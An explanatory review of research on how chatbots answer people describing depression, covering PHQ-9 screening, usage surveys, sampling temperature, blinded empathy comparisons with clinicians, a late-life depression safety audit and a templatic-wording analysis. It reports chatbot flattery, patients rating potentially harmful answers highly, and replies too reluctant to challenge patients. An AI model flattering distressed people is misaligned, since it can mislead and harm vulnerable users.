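# How language models respond to people who describe depression: fluency, perceived empathy and unstable answers

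## How models answer people who describe depression, and what studies measure

A language model is a program trained on text that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a chatbot is a product built on one. Companies offer general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mainly for search, writing and work, but many people also tell these chatbots that they feel low, exhausted or depressed. Since about 2023, physicians, psychologists and computer scientists have studied the replies, mostly by asking readers how empathic the replies seem. Readers often rate the models' replies above those of human helpers.

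Suppose someone types, "I can barely get out of bed." A model might reply, "Low energy is a common symptom of depression. Regular sleep, daylight and gentle exercise can help, and a doctor can go through treatment with you." It might instead say, "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting. When everything feels this heavy, it makes sense that getting up takes all you have." Or it might ask, "How long has it been like this? Is it more that your body feels worn out, or that nothing seems worth getting up for?"

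All three replies are grammatical, natural and polite. The first gives information but assumes depression from a seven-word message. The second offers validation, telling the person that their feelings are understandable, but contains no questions or new information. The third is meant to find out what is wrong. Which reply the person needs depends on facts missing from the message. The person may have flu, have lost a parent last week, or have felt this way since the spring and be in some danger.

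### Depression and the PHQ-9

The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Depression* describes the condition as a low mood, or a loss of pleasure or interest, that lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Other symptoms can include disturbed sleep, changed appetite, tiredness, poor concentration, low self-worth, hopelessness and thoughts about dying. The duration helps to separate depression from ordinary ups and downs of mood. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) adds that the symptoms interfere with day-to-day functioning, and that some people have only a few while others have many. The message about getting out of bed suggests trouble with functioning and perhaps tiredness, but it doesn't mention mood or say how long this has lasted.

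Researchers usually score severity with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that people fill in themselves. Respondents report how often each of nine symptoms has troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27 (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*). Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. Someone who reports low mood and tiredness nearly every day (3 points each), poor sleep and loss of interest on more than half the days (2 each), and no other symptoms scores 10, the usual threshold for a referral.

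That threshold is a screen, not a diagnosis. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study of patients at US sleep centres, cites a meta-analysis of about 44,500 people that checked the PHQ-9 against diagnostic interviews. Compared with semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer can ask follow-up questions, a score of 10 or more identified 88% of people with a current depressive episode and correctly excluded 86% of those without one. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed, the questionnaire will flag 88 of them and 126 of the other 900, so most of the people flagged will not have the disorder. A drop in PHQ-9 scores is still the closest thing this field has to a common measure of improvement.

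### How many people take emotional problems to chatbots

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health support depend on whom pollsters ask and what they count. In *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, Pew Research Center asked US adults whether they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, asked about mental health information or advice, which includes looking up the symptoms of an anxiety disorder once. In *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), RAND asked about advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and most such moments are not illness. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* covers only people who already use generative AI. An 18-country survey by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos used the broadest wording, "mental health-related questions",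 as Iraola Iribarren (2026) reported in *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support*. Sandle (2026) reported a strikingly low figure from England in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*.

| Source | People surveyed | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandle | Adolescents in England | Turning to chatbots for mental health support | Nearly 3% |
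| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| RAND | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in the US, November 2025 | Ever using chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* | 584 adult users of generative AI | Emotional support or coping advice | 29.3% |
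| Iraola Iribarren | 19,000 adults in 18 countries, January–February 2026 | AI tools for mental health-related questions | 63% |

The numbers are closer where the definitions match. KFF's 16% includes the 9% of all adults who had talked through personal concerns with an AI tool as if with a companion, almost the same as Pew's 10%. About one in ten US adults is therefore a reasonable figure for emotional support in the narrow sense. Among adults under 30, it is about one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Use is also growing, from 13.1% in one RAND survey to 19.2% in a similar one a year later.

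Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, tried to reconcile estimates that run from 3% to 70% of AI users, and settled on roughly 27%. Their review shows that estimates vary widely with the method. Five polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, while fourteen online polls that had no such check, or described none, averaged 35.8%. The 27% also includes KFF's 16%, which is a share of all adults rather than of AI users. One of the lowest figures they discuss is a share of conversations rather than people. Anthropic, which makes Claude, classed 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations as emotional. That share could be small even if many people have such conversations, as long as each person has them only occasionally.

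Distressed people seem to turn to chatbots more. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* reports that 29.3% of all users did so, compared with 47.0% of those in severe distress. Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 US adults in spring 2025 and found that 32.0% of those who used AI every day scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. They counted AI use of any kind, including use at work. They also measured AI use and depression at the same time, so depression may lead to heavier use, heavier use may deepen depression, or something else may cause both.

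In Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 66% of the people who had sought mental health support from chatbots had used general-purpose ones, and 29% had used products made for mental health, such as Wysa or Woebot. RAND found that 63% of the young people in its study who used chatbots this way had told no one about it. In the same group, 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers warn that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. The wider public is more sceptical. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, 17% think they do more to help, and 33% are unsure.

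### How a model produces a reply

A chatbot's model receives more than the seven-word message about getting out of bed. The company that runs the product normally puts a system prompt first, with standing instructions on matters such as tone, length and what to do when someone mentions suicide. The user usually cannot see this prompt. The conversation so far follows it, and some products add notes saved from earlier conversations. The model uses all this text to compute a score for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

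The picking usually involves chance. If z_i is the score of word i, its probability is proportional to exp(z_i/T), or in full:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, a setting the developer chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring word, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the words. In an invented example, only three words could open the reply, and each leads into one of the three answers above.

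| First word | Likely continuation | Score z | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm | so sorry, that sounds exhausting | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| How | long has it been like this? | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Low | energy is a common symptom | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At T = 1, two people who send the same message have a 49% chance of getting replies that start with different words. The chance falls to 23% at T = 0.5 and rises to 61% at T = 2. The first word affects the rest of the reply because the model computes every later score from the text already written. After "How", a question is almost certain to follow, while a reply that starts with "I'm" may never include one.

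Most differences of this sort are harmless, since "that sounds exhausting" and "that sounds really hard" mean much the same thing. Prompt instability means that the substance of the answer changes when someone sends the same or a similar message again. Lowering the temperature does not remove it. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the top-scoring word, so in principle the same text gets the same reply. But rewording the complaint as "I can hardly get up in the mornings", or changing the system prompt, changes the scores and can therefore change the reply.

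### Fluency and the kinds of empathy

Fluency is how grammatical, natural and easy to read a text is, whatever its content. Current models are almost always fluent, so fluency no longer distinguishes good answers to depressed people from bad ones. Expressed empathy is wording that conveys understanding of and concern for another person's feelings, such as "I'm so sorry" in the second reply. Perceived empathy is how empathic a reader judges the reply to be. The reader may be the recipient or a third-party rater, who scores a reply written to somebody else. Recipients and raters can disagree about the same sentence, because only the recipient knows whether "everything feels this heavy" is true.

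Sorin, Brin and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Empathy*, make the usual distinction between cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's feelings, and affective empathy, which is having emotions in response to them. They reviewed twelve studies and concluded that models show elements of cognitive empathy, such as recognising emotions, but assumed that models have no emotional experience. A rating scale cannot settle whether a model feels empathy when it replies. It also cannot settle this for a tired counsellor repeating a kind sentence they have typed many times.

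Clinical appropriateness is a separate quality. A clinically appropriate reply suits the person's condition and risk, includes the necessary questions and points to care when the person needs it. A reply can be warm and well written but clinically poor, as the second reply above would be if the person in bed had stopped eating.

### How researchers score replies, and what each design can show

The most common measure is a rating from 1 to 5. In *The Pursuit of Empathy*, for example, BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) had 116 people rate replies to invented messages from people with post-traumatic stress disorder. They also ran automatic metrics that compare a reply with a model answer, but they caution that these metrics mainly capture fluency and surface similarity and are significantly limited as a guide to empathy or clinical appropriateness. The studies that Sorin and colleagues reviewed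 use different measures, including scales from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 5, preferences between two replies, and a psychological test of emotional awareness, so their average scores cannot be compared directly.

Researchers compare results across scales by converting them to a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If model replies average 4.0 and human replies 3.5, and the standard deviation is 1.0, the difference is 0.5. If the scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same gap would give 1.0. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With normally distributed scores, a difference of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen reply from the higher-scoring group outscores one from the other group about 64% of the time.

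A single rating does not show what the rater responded to. In 2020, Ashish Sharma and colleagues proposed a finer scheme, EPITOME, which they developed using online peer-support posts. It splits expressed empathy into three parts and grades each as absent, weak or strong (0, 1 or 2). Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations convey an understanding of what the person feels or has been through. Explorations ask about feelings and experiences that the person has not mentioned. The second invented reply would score well on the first two parts and zero on explorations. The third would score only on explorations, and the informational one would probably score zero on all three, even if the person wanted information. Scores also depend on which parts a scheme includes. BN and colleagues' three-part scheme covers recognising emotion, normalising distress and supportive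 reflection, so a reply could satisfy all of it without asking a question.

Much of the research is single-turn, meaning that it studies one reply to one message. In a blinded comparison, raters score replies without knowing who or what wrote them, so the scores show which text they prefer without the influence of their opinions of machines. Analyses of wording look for the features, such as length or validating phrases, that go with high scores. Other studies test whether ratings are steady enough to support a conclusion by comparing raters with one another and with automated judges (models or classifiers that score replies in place of people). In an experiment with psychotherapy-style prompting, researchers instruct the model to reason or reply according to a school of therapy and change nothing else, so that any change in the ratings comes from the instruction.

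In stability tests, researchers repeat or reword a message and record how much the substance of the answer changes. Auditors pose as users of a deployed chatbot, which shows how the whole product, including its system prompt and safeguards, behaved on the day of the test. Studies of recipients can establish whether the person in distress felt understood, which third-party raters cannot know. Randomised trials test whether depression itself eases, by assigning patients to use a chatbot or not and having them fill in a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 before and after.

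## Blinded comparisons of model replies with each other and with human replies

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of a chatbot with clinicians, though it had little to do with depression. The researchers randomly selected 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where health professionals with verified credentials answer medical questions for free. People had asked about problems such as a swallowed toothpick, bleach in an eye and a cough that had lasted for weeks, and a physician had already answered each question. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers entered each question into a new session of the chatbot, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the answer.

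The researchers deleted phrases that would identify the chatbot, put its answer and the physician's in random order, and showed them to licensed health professionals who were also co-authors of the paper. Three raters evaluated the answers to each question, choosing the better one and scoring both from 1 to 5 for quality and for "empathy or bedside manner". They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. For empathy, 45.1% of the chatbot's answers scored 4 or more, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

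So more than half of the chatbot's answers were also rated below "empathetic", and the ratio was almost ten to one in large part because the physicians were so brusque. The physician's answer about the bleach began, "Sounds like you will be fine", then gave brief advice and the number of a poison line. The chatbot's answer began with sympathy, then explained how to rinse the eye, for how long, and when to see a doctor. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, which may explain part of the gap. A runner who had hit their head got a plain list of danger signs from the physician. The raters scored that list higher for quality than the chatbot's answer, 4.67 against 4.33, but all three preferred the chatbot's answer, which scored 4.67 for empathy against 2.33.

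### Three pooled estimates

Other teams have since run similar tests with questions about cancer, lupus, autism and blood results. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) found 15 such studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the human professionals. The other two both concerned dermatology. Thirteen studies, not quite the same ones, had enough data to pool, and the standardized mean difference was 0.87 in favor of chatbots (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot reply outscores a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

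Individual studies varied widely around the average, from −0.99, where dermatologists easily beat GPT-3.5, to 2.08, for replies to patients' complaints. The forum study by Ayers and colleagues was near the top, at 1.91. The four studies of GPT-3.5 averaged 0.51, with an interval that includes zero, and the nine of GPT-4 averaged 1.03. The GPT-4 results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from about −0.1 to 2.1. The only study of mental health support in the pool, by Yonatan-Leus and Brukner, was close to the overall average, at 0.97. It compared GPT-4 with licensed mental health professionals on a public forum, and its raters were a psychology undergraduate and an intern.

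The highest of the three pooled figures comes from the fewest studies. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of 1.02, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.60, based on four studies, none of them about depression. The review included ten studies, eight of which measured empathy. A commentary on the review, *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (Mishuris, Murray and Pandita, 2026), incorrectly attributes the 1.02 to all ten.

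It isn't clear which four studies Richter and colleagues used. Their results section lists studies of multiple sclerosis, autism, inflammatory bowel disease and questions from an online platform. Their methods section replaces the bowel disease study, which had found almost no difference (3.98 for ChatGPT against 3.95 for the specialists), with the forum study by Ayers and colleagues. Howcroft and colleagues calculated effects for the other four studies. If we use their figures and count the bowel disease study as zero, the plain average is about 0.6 for the first set and about 1.1 for the second.

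People did not always prefer the chatbot's answer when it scored higher on empathy. In the autism study, by He and colleagues, ChatGPT scored higher than the physicians on empathy, but evaluators chose the physicians' answers 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%. In another reviewed study, by Armbruster and colleagues, patients gave high ratings to a few ChatGPT answers that physicians marked as potentially harmful. Mishuris and colleagues accept the empathy finding but argue that these high ratings of potentially harmful answers should influence deployment decisions more than the size of the empathy effect. The human experts in Armbruster's study gave more harmful suggestions than ChatGPT, so the finding warrants caution about patients' ratings but doesn't show that the experts' answers were safer.

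The lowest estimate comes from psychology. Desmond Ong and colleagues pooled 19 effects in *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, which supports their wider review, *AI-Generated Empathy*. The pooled effect was 0.54, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), which also reports a new test. In that test, raters read replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies by people with a psychology background averaged 3.71 for empathy, and those of three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, a difference of 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations. The gaps may be smaller than in the medical studies because the human writers had different aims. People replying to someone who wants support are trying to comfort them, while physicians answering medical questions mainly want to settle the question.

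### Six models and eight trainee therapists

Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, tested human and model replies within a treatment for depression. Behavioural activation is a form of cognitive behavioural therapy in which patients plan and gradually resume activities that low mood has made them drop. The human replies came from eight psychotherapists in training at Hannover Medical School, most in their second year and seven already seeing outpatients. The other replies came from six spring 2024 models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro 1.5, Claude Opus, Llama 3 70B and Command R+. A one-line system prompt in German told each model that it was an expert in psychotherapy.

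The trainees and the models worked through ten scenarios from therapy sessions, such as a patient crying because they had not managed a difficult task. For each one, they described what the patient was probably feeling and thinking, outlined how they would continue the therapy, and wrote a reply to the patient. Two licensed psychotherapists scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The trainees then attended a five-hour workshop, studied handouts and sample transcripts for five weeks, and took the test again. For their second attempt, the models received the same material in the prompt, except Llama 3, which received a summary because the full material did not fit.

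| Average score (1 to 5) | Trainees before | Trainees after | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.14 | 3.64 | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Adherence to therapy principles | 2.79 | 3.54 | 3.31 | 3.96 |
| Quality of validation | 2.78 | 3.43 | 3.78 | 4.08 |
| Anticipating the patient's thoughts | 3.53 | 4.01 | 4.54 | 4.43 |
| Anticipating the patient's emotions | 3.36 | 3.80 | 4.69 | 4.40 |

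The gap in empathy before training is large. If each of the six models is paired with each of the eight trainees, the model scores higher in about 46 of the 48 pairs. The difference was still not statistically significant, because the researchers ran many tests and therefore required a P value below .005, and this comparison had a P value of .005. They call it a nonsignificant trend in their results, but in the abstract they list it among the models' advantages without that caveat.

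The result missed the significance threshold more because the sample was small than because the direction was in doubt. The published P values match a normal approximation, and an exact calculation, assuming no tied scores, would give about .003. After training, the smaller gap of 0.71 did pass, at P = .004. A bigger problem is that the six models are not a random sample, and two of them are versions of GPT-4, so the P value provides little evidence about models in general.

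With the training material, the models' mean adherence score rose from 3.31 to 3.96, while their empathy score did not change. All six models improved on adherence, but with only six models the test's P value cannot fall below .03, so this rise could not have passed the threshold either. Without the material, as in an ordinary chatbot, the models' replies seemed highly empathic but followed the therapy only moderately well. They followed it somewhat less closely than the trained trainees' replies did (3.54), but scored well above them for empathy.

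The test conditions favoured the models. The models could use the training material during the second test, while the trainees worked from memory. The trainees also wrote by hand and had 90 minutes for 20 multiple-choice and 30 open questions, or less than two minutes per question. Napiwotzki and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the human answers shorter and lowered their scores.

### Therapists with time to write

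Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, gave the human writers a fairer chance by choosing internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, where writing good replies is part of the therapist's job. Patients in this treatment work through exercises online and exchange written messages with a therapist. The patients in the experiment were invented and had functional somatic disorder (persistent and disabling bodily symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better) rather than depression.

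Four clinical psychologists who had delivered the treatment wrote the human replies. They could spend up to 30 minutes on each message and typically used 18. A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters answered the same messages. Its prompt contained a summary of the treatment and an instruction to be professional, empathic and helpful. The replies were nearly the same length, with a median of 1,587 characters for the psychologists and 1,674 for the model. Fifty-four psychologists and doctors, most of them experienced with the disorder, rated the replies to five messages without knowing who or what had written them.

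The model still scored higher on empathy, but only by 4.31 to 4.08 (a standardized mean difference of 0.42). The model and the psychologists scored about the same on overall quality and fidelity to the treatment. The psychologists scored slightly higher on helpfulness (3.93 against 3.85), but that difference could easily be due to chance. In written comments, raters described the model's replies as polished and empathetic but also generic, sometimes excessively empathetic, and too reluctant to challenge the patient, which could reinforce avoidance. They found the psychologists' replies less tidy but more concrete and personal. Only 30 of the 54 raters commented, and those with reservations may have been more likely to do so. The psychologists also wrote in Danish, and their replies may have lost some warmth when translated into English.

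Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, studied whole sessions instead of single messages and used no human raters. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for changing something, such as their drinking or how regularly they take their medication. The researchers collected transcripts of 154 sessions, including demonstrations and role-plays, from public websites. At each of the therapists' 3,706 turns, they gave GPT-4o mini the preceding conversation, had it write the next turn and compared the result with what the therapist said.

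Similarity in meaning (on a scale from −1 to 1) averaged 0.29. An automated judge's scores for how well the replies fitted the conversation (from 0 to 1) averaged 0.72. The two scores were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). Without human ratings, or a baseline of replies taken from the wrong conversation, neither average shows whether the model's replies were good.

Where the model's replies differed most from the therapists', the therapists tended to clarify something, ask a direct follow-up question or close the session, while the model often began with an empathic statement and a reflection. The model's turns were also much longer. Both scores fell very slightly as sessions went on. The transcript always continued with the human therapist's words, so clients never responded to the model's replies and the study did not test the model in conversation.

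### Comparing models with each other

Leading models tend to get similar empathy scores. The three models in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* scored within 0.06 points of one another. One study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed found no significant difference between ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, though both scored higher than Mistral's Le Chat. Not every model outscores humans, since ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model, scored no higher than physicians in the autism study. For newer models answering Reddit health questions, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports that assessors disagreed that the answers were empathetic slightly more often for GPT-5 than for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

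Larger differences appear when clinicians judge whether the advice is safe to follow. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 90 questions about depression in people aged 65 or older to three consumer chatbots in July 2026: ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant), Gemini (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and ByteDance's Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro). A third of the questions were from the viewpoint of a relative or other carer. A third were high-risk, meaning the right advice was an immediate emergency or crisis assessment. Two psychiatrists, who did not know which chatbot had produced which answer, compared each answer with a standard fixed in advance, and a third psychiatrist settled their important disagreements.

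An answer counted as clinically acceptable only if it was accurate apart from minor omissions, unlikely to cause harm, free of major safety errors and urgent enough, and if it identified every warning sign that affected what to do next. This standard is difficult to meet for older patients. Waiting a few weeks for an antidepressant to work is sound general advice, but it can be dangerous for someone who also reports repeated falls, growing confusion or being unable to eat.

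| Outcome | ChatGPT | Gemini | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable, all 90 questions | 78.9% | 72.2% | 60.0% |
| Clinically acceptable, 30 high-risk questions | 63.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Advice not urgent enough, 30 high-risk questions | 16.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Major safety error, all 90 questions | 5.6% | 10.0% | 16.7% |

ChatGPT, the best of the three chatbots, failed on 19 questions, more than one in five, and 11 of those failures were on the high-risk third of the questions. Its lead over Gemini could be due to chance, but both did significantly better than Doubao, the only one the researchers used without a paid subscription. Eight of ChatGPT's 19 failed answers fell below the standard for accuracy. The rest were accurate enough but failed on safety, urgency or a missed warning sign. When the researchers sent 30 of the questions again ten days later, the advice stayed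 clinically the same in 90.0% of cases for ChatGPT, 83.3% for Gemini and 73.3% for Doubao.

Xiao and colleagues built the set as a stress test, so the 78.9% does not estimate how often ChatGPT handles everyday questions well. They had no clinicians answer the questions and did not score empathy, so their results can't show whether a family doctor would have done better or worse, or whether the most comforting answers were the safest.

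### Weaknesses of the design, and a defence

Nearly all of these comparisons end after one reply, which favours replies that are complete in themselves. A therapist who wants to know how long a low mood has lasted will ask, but raters who see only one reply miss the useful part of the exchange, which comes after the patient answers. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, a 2026 article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, notes that claims about superior AI empathy come from experiments with short emotional passages. The little evidence on longer exchanges is less favourable to the models. The bowel disease study that Richter and colleagues reviewed included a separate analysis of excerpts from consultations with several turns, in which raters found ChatGPT less empathic than the physicians and worse overall.

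Many of the human writers were busy or had a different job to do. The studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review include reception nurses and patient relations officers as well as physicians. Professionals answered their own patients with the records at hand in only two of the 15 studies. Researchers still publish such comparisons. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026) showed 224 people a physiotherapist's forum reply of about 55 words, followed by a ChatGPT-4 reply of about 290. The replies always appeared in that order, and the study used only one question. Of the participants, 85.7% rated the longer reply higher for empathy.

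The gap between model and human replies seems to depend partly on who wrote the human replies and how. It was 1.91 for volunteer physicians on a forum, but only about 0.4 for people with a psychology background and for therapists who had time to write. Professional training alone does not explain this, since the licensed professionals in Yonatan-Leus and Brukner's study scored 0.97 below GPT-4. Time, effort and reply length may matter as much as training.

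The people who scored empathy were nearly always judging exchanges they had not taken part in. This was true of all 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, even when the raters were patients with the same illness. Fourteen of the studies used unvalidated measures, mostly a single question. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six.

Most of the pooled evidence also concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Results with newer models are mixed. In the OMNI evaluation, replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored better than physicians' Reddit replies on almost every criterion, including empathy. But in *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, 129 people compared discharge texts from an emergency eye clinic and rated the clinician's text more empathic than GPT-5's (4.30 vs. 3.97).

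Removing the names does not always hide who wrote a reply. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians with a chatbot on questions about medicines, evaluators recognised between 98.6% and 100% of the chatbot's replies. Lamm and colleagues' raters recognised 63% of the model's replies, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Recognition should lower the models' empathy ratings, because Rubin, Li and colleagues found in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* that people rate a text as less empathic when they think a machine wrote it. Imperfect blinding is therefore more likely to have narrowed the gap than to have created it.

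Other studies have also found the gap, which makes it hard to dismiss as an accident of one forum or one group of raters. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison by Ayers and colleagues with a large sample of online participants who had no part in designing the study, and they also rated the chatbot's replies as more empathic. Quartz describes a 2025 experiment on couple therapy in which 830 people could not reliably tell ChatGPT-4's replies from those of 13 licensed therapists and rated the model's replies as warmer. In other studies, participants preferred model replies even to those of trained crisis responders, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. When Lamm and colleagues compared the model's replies with replies of similar length by therapists who knew the treatment and had time to write, the model's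 replies still scored 0.22 points higher on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.37).

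## Analyses of wording: why model replies read as empathic

To find out which parts of a reply readers like, researchers have taken replies apart and counted what is in them.

In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) had 202 people rate the empathy of replies by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral to 120 Reddit posts about subjects such as work, parenting and anxiety. They then used the words in each reply to predict its rating. Apologies ("sorry", "really sorry") and a broken-heart emoji were associated with higher scores. However, only Llama 2 used emojis, so the emoji result may only reflect higher ratings for that model's replies.

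The three models used different words. GPT-4 Turbo often used "completely understandable", Llama 2 wrote "hey" and "totally", and Mistral often apologised. Yet GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 scored almost the same for empathy, 4.04 and 4.02 out of 5, so particular words probably explain little of what readers liked. GPT-4 Turbo also seemed to write empathically by default. In a smaller test, a request for very high empathy barely changed its score (4.14 against 4.09), while a request for very low empathy cut it to 2.21.

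### Ten tactics

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Emma Gueorguieva and colleagues classified phrases into ten tactics by what they do for the person reading them. A writer can express an emotion, validate the person's feelings, paraphrase what the person said, or encourage them (empowerment). A writer can also give advice, give information, or suggest a different way of seeing the situation (reappraisal). The other three tactics are asking questions, offering personal help (assistance), and mentioning similar experiences of one's own (self-disclosure).

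The researchers analysed 3,265 model replies and 1,290 human ones in two studies. The first study used the replies to 101 Reddit posts for which the models had outscored the human writers on empathy. The 27 human writers had degrees in psychology or a related field and were told to reply as a close friend would. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 received a short prompt to act as a peer supporter and write an empathic reply of 100 to 150 words. Three people developed the labelling scheme and applied it by hand.

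In the second study, the researchers took 1,000 posts and the most popular comment of at least 100 words under each. They compared these comments with replies from newer versions of the same models and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the tactics.

In the first study, models and people both averaged between 5.1 and 5.5 different tactics per reply, but the models used mostly the same ones from reply to reply. All three models paraphrased in at least 97% of their replies, validated in at least 90% and gave advice in at least 89%. The human writers also paraphrased and gave advice in about 90% of their replies, but they used the other tactics more evenly.

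### The template

The models also put their tactics in much the same order. To describe it, Gueorguieva and colleagues gave each tactic a letter and borrowed a notation that programmers use to search text. The opening pattern is:

X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+

A question mark means the preceding item appears once or not at all. Square brackets mean any one of the letters inside, and a plus sign means one or more. So a reply may start with an emotional expression (X?). It must then paraphrase, validate or do both ([PV]+). It may add one emotional expression or one piece of encouragement ([XE]?), and it ends with advice, information or more paraphrasing ([AIP]+).

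The full template continues with two rounds of [VXER]+[AIP]+. In each round, the reply returns to validation, emotion, encouragement or reappraisal, and then to advice, information or paraphrasing. The table applies the template to an invented reply to "I can barely get out of bed."

| Words in the reply | Tactic | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry. | Emotional expression (X) | X? |
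| It sounds as if getting up takes everything you have, | Paraphrasing (P) | [PV]+ |
| and that would wear anyone down. | Validation (V) | [PV]+ |
| You're stronger than you feel right now. | Empowerment (E) | [XE]? |
| You could start by opening the curtains. | Advice (A) | [AIP]+ |
| Daylight helps to set the body clock. | Information (I) | [AIP]+ |
| This heaviness can lift. | Reappraisal (R) | [VXER]+ |
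| Try asking a doctor about treatment. | Advice (A) | [AIP]+ |
| Lots of people feel like this. | Validation (V) | [VXER]+ |
| Eat something small today if you can. | Advice (A) | [AIP]+ |
| I'm here whenever you want to talk. | Assistance | Not covered |

The opening pattern covers the first six of the reply's eleven tactics (55%), and the full template covers ten (91%). If the reply had begun with "How long has it been like this?", neither would have matched, because matching starts at the first tactic and the template doesn't include questions. A shorter reply also counts as a match for the full template if all of its tactics fit one of the earlier stages.

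| Writer | Replies that fit the opening pattern | Share of each covered | Replies that fit the full template | Share of each covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | | |
| People with a psychology background | 61.0% | 46.7% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 50.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 58.3% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 60.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| **Second study** | | | | |
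| Reddit commenters | 11.7% | 44.8% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 49.8% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 55.1% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 35.6% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The researchers developed the template on the first study's replies, and it fits 83% to 90% of them. The second study is the fairer test, and there the template fits 60% to 83% of the replies. In the replies that fit, it covers 81% to 92% of the tactics.

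Paraphrasing belongs to both [PV] and [AIP], so a reply that validates and then paraphrases fits the template's opening pattern without offering any advice. Some replies in the second study must have matched this way, because the full template fits 82.9% of Llama 3.3's replies, but at most 74.2% contained advice (54.6%) or information (19.6%).

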